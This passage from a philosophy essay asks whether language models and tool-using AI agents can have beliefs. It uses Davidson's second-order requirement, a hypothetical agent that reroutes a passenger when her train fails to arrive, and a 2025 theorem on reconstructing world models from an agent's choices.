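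A model that couldn't distinguish beliefs from facts should have had similar trouble with questions about James. A more likely explanation is that people often say "I believe" just to make a claim tentatively, and developers train chatbots to correct false claims. The model may therefore have answered whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. These failures are weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of belief. Correct answers about James are also weak evidence that it has the concept, because the answer to "James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*?" is "yes" whatever *p* is.

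The experiment measured beliefs that models attribute to other people. It didn't test whether a model could recognise a false belief of its own. It used models from 2025 and earlier, so its percentages may not apply to current models.

### The word "belief" without the belief

A language model is nearly the opposite of the dog, which acts on its expectation but probably has no concept of belief. The model can define belief, summarise Davidson, discuss what James falsely thinks and write "I was wrong about the train", but it is doubtful whether it ever expected a train.

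This doesn't refute the second-order requirement, which makes the concept of belief necessary for belief but not sufficient, and so allows for a system that has the concept but no beliefs. But Davidson couldn't accept that such a system exists, because he thought that having the concept involved having beliefs about beliefs. He would have to say either that the model has only the word "belief" and not the concept, or that it has beliefs.

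Davidson would probably have chosen the first. In an essay on Alan Turing's proposal to test for thought through typed conversation, he argued that conversation alone couldn't show that a machine meant anything by its words, because the questioner would also have to see how the words were connected with objects and events. That seems right, but it makes having the concept of belief less useful as a test of who has beliefs. Before language models, anyone who could fluently discuss her own mistakes obviously had beliefs. Now we have to find out whether "I was wrong about the train" is connected with an earlier state that, like the states we look for in the dog, was about something (here, the train), affected what the system did, and turned out to be wrong.

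A defender of the requirement could answer that both are needed, and that a state of this kind becomes a belief only when whoever has it can think of it as a belief. Research on language models doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't help the defender explain why the dog's expectation is not a belief. Animals and young children are still the strongest counterexamples to the requirement, since it is easier to agree that they have beliefs than that a chatbot does.

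### An assistant that misses the train

Suppose the passenger asks an AI agent to get her home by six. The agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read live train data, buy tickets and send messages. The agent estimates that the 17:05 has a 0.93 chance of arriving on time and buys her a ticket. At 17:06 the data show no train. The agent looks up the delay, works out that the train would now get her home at half past six, buys a bus ticket and tells her where the bus stops.

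The original forecasting program might have produced the same 0.93, but it would not have acted on it. The agent's prediction led it to buy a ticket, and the missing train led it to buy another. If the passenger had said she would rather have dinner in town if the train wasn't on time, the same information would have led the agent to book a table. So the agent has an expectation. The most direct form of Shanahan's argument also doesn't apply to it, because it gets evidence about the railway from outside its own text, even if only through someone else's sensors.

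A few lines of ordinary code could buy a bus ticket whenever the 17:05 didn't appear. The agent is a better candidate for belief because it can use the information in ways nobody has written a rule for. It might tell her sister to start eating, or point out that the pharmacy near her house will have closed by the time she arrives. Stich looked for this openness to inference, and a system can predict, act and check in a loop without having it.

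It is less clear what would have the belief. The network stays the same during the errand, and the information that the train is missing is only in a written record, which the program feeds back into the network at each step. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. They argued that the notebook's contents can be among his beliefs, because he relies on them as other people rely on memory. If they are right, the belief about the train could belong to the whole agent, including its record, for as long as the errand lasts.

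The agent's goal also comes from someone else. It tries to get the passenger home because she asked it to, whereas the dog would want its owner even if no one had told it to wait. A human assistant also works towards other people's goals, but she has her own reasons for doing the job. A goal that comes from someone else may be enough if belief requires only that information guide action together with some goal, but probably not if being wrong has to matter to the believer. The passenger being late is a problem for the agent only if her instructions make it one.

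While replanning, the agent may write "I assumed the 17:05 would run, and I was wrong". To test whether this sentence affects what the agent does next, a researcher could delete it from the record, leave in "the 17:05 has not arrived", and rerun the next step many times. If the agent buys the same bus ticket just as often, it was replanning from information about the train. If it becomes less likely to check its other assumptions, such as whether the bus runs on Sundays, the sentence was helping it search for mistakes, as Shoemaker thought self-knowledge helps people. Either result would be about how well the agent revises its plan. The agent needs only the facts about trains and buses to decide on the bus.

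### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem in 2025 that seems to connect successful action with something like belief. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, including ones that take many steps. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible at all goals up to a certain length, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. The model gives the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another. It becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

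The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose an agent can send trains along a coastal line, where each has a 0.1 chance of being late. It can aim to send 100 trains with either at most 10 late or more than 10 late, and its first move must show which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most 10 being late is about 0.58, so a perfect agent will choose that goal. If the limit is 9 instead, the chance of staying within it is about 0.45, so the agent will aim to exceed it. An observer can infer from the point at which the agent switches that about one train in ten is late, much as one can work out the passenger's credence from the bets she accepts.

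The result provably fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, because such an agent can always choose the best next step without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. So the theorem supports the idea that flexible, long-range planning requires more knowledge of the world than simply reacting does.

The theorem establishes what an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices, but not how the agent produces them, so it doesn't show that the agent has a belief about the coastal line. A physicist could work out the strength of gravity from enough of a tennis player's shots, but the player may have no opinion about its value. For Dennett, a pattern of choices as rich as the theorem requires might be enough for belief. Fodor would also want to know whether the agent contains representations that play the right part in its reasoning.

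The reconstructed model describes trains and lines, not the agent's own beliefs. The theorem therefore doesn't support the second-order requirement, although it doesn't rule out that some agents need to represent their own beliefs to perform that well. It also doesn't apply to a pure predictor, which has no goals to test.

It assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that the environment has a finite number of states and follows fixed rules, and that the agent is good at every goal up to the chosen length. The passenger's travel agent sees only the train data, and it may be good at booking buses but bad at arranging refunds. To find out what it represents about the 17:05, researchers would still have to examine its activations or test what else it does when the train doesn't come.
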